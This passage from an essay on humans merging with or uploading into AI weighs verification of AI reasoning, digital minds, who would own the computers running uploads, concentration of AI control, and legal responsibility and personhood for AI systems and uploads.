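Someone also has to check that the AI is pursuing the goal it was given. On the December podcast, one of the hosts talked about machines writing mathematical proofs 250,000 pages long. At two minutes a page, a mathematician would need more than a thousand eight-hour days to read one. Programs such as Lean can check every step for her if people have stated exactly what the proof should establish. But nobody can state what a good health policy should achieve that exactly, so a minister who asks an AI for a policy must either study its reasoning at human speed or trust it.

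People might instead become digital themselves. Chalmers thinks that in the long run, anyone who wants to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up the biological core. A digital person could run faster whenever the hardware improved, so she would no longer slow the AI down. But anyone who wanted to become digital would have to accept the risk that the digital person was somebody else. She would also have to wait for the technology, which has not yet produced a faithful copy of even a worm. Her digital mind would still be built like a human's, and it would have to compete with minds engineered for the purpose. To keep up, she might have to alter herself until very little of the original design remained. Something that began as a human might then be in control, but people who wanted humans in control could reasonably feel that this fell short of what they had asked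 for.

### Who would be allowed to merge?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, thinks even a successful merge would be bad. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud, and Torres asks who would own the computers running such minds. Torres also expects the richest people to keep the digital afterlife for themselves, as they already keep to gated communities and private bunkers.

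The prediction about access is the weaker part of this argument. People who buy bunkers may still want to sell uploading widely, since computing companies usually want as many customers as they can get. Musk told Axios in 2018 that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly on it. Kurzweil has long argued that new technologies become cheap by the time they work well. That is true of phones, but surgery has been slower to get cheaper. Most of the deaf people who could benefit from a cochlear implant still don't have one.

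Torres's question about ownership is harder to answer, because paying to use a computer doesn't make someone its owner. A woman who stops paying for her phone loses the phone, but if she ran on a company's computers and could not pay, the company could switch her off or slow her down until she could no longer follow what was happening. Cheap access would not protect her from this. She would need legal rights against the owner, or a computer of her own.

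SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports Altman's fear that a few companies or people might end up controlling AI while everyone else loses their say. He was talking about AI in general, but the danger would be greater if the same companies also ran their customers' minds. A faster link between a brain and an AI would also give anyone who took control of the AI faster access to that brain. Wait But Why adds that a hacker who got into a brain interface might change how someone votes without her noticing.

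Torres's deeper objection is that uploads would not be human. They would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly, so Torres expects them to dissolve into a hive mind and classes them as a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that even Altman's "good case" would mean the end of humanity. The hive mind is a guess, since uploads that could share everything might still want some privacy. But if everyone chose to upload and survived it, *Homo sapiens* would still disappear, even though no one had died.

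Defenders of merger can argue that people matter more than their species, and that uploads who kept human culture and affections would be humanity in the sense that counts, much like Moravec's machine descendants. This is persuasive if everyone chooses freely. Musk speaks of links for everyone who wants one, and Goertzel expected only some people to leave their bodies behind. But the argument for merging is that those who refuse will end up like house cats or, in Goertzel's comparison, amoebas. If that argument is right, people who would much rather stay as they are may feel they have no choice.

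### Responsibility

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Such a legal change could come long before any upload. He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

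Suppose a prison uses an AI to decide who gets parole, and it keeps a harmless man locked up for two more years. If the AI is a legal person, the officials who bought it and the company that built it can both blame the AI, which has no money and can't be meaningfully punished with prison. Legal personhood doesn't have to shield the people responsible, since corporations are legal persons too and courts can still punish their directors. But corporations have also helped many people avoid blame, so the Pope's worry has some historical basis.

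The objection is about AI systems, so it doesn't obviously apply to people who have merged with them. Musk's idea of merger also suggests an answer to it. He said of the AI layer that "it's not some thing that you offload to, it's you". If so, the AI layer's decisions would be the person's own, and she could no more blame the machine for them than she could blame her cortex.

This works only as long as she controls the AI. Courts don't usually punish a driver for a crash caused by an unexpected seizure, even though the seizure happened in his own brain. If an implanted AI made a woman swerve, a judge would want to know whether she had chosen to, the AI had malfunctioned, or the company had changed it overnight. To find out, he would have to work out where she ended and the machine began. In a world where that boundary was impossible to define, as Goertzel put it, he could not decide whom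 to hold responsible.

An upload raises the opposite problem. If Anna survived as a computer program, denying her legal personhood would be a terrible wrong, and a rule against rights for AI systems might do that. Lawmakers could exempt uploads, but they would need a way to tell Anna from an AI that had only learned to talk like her.
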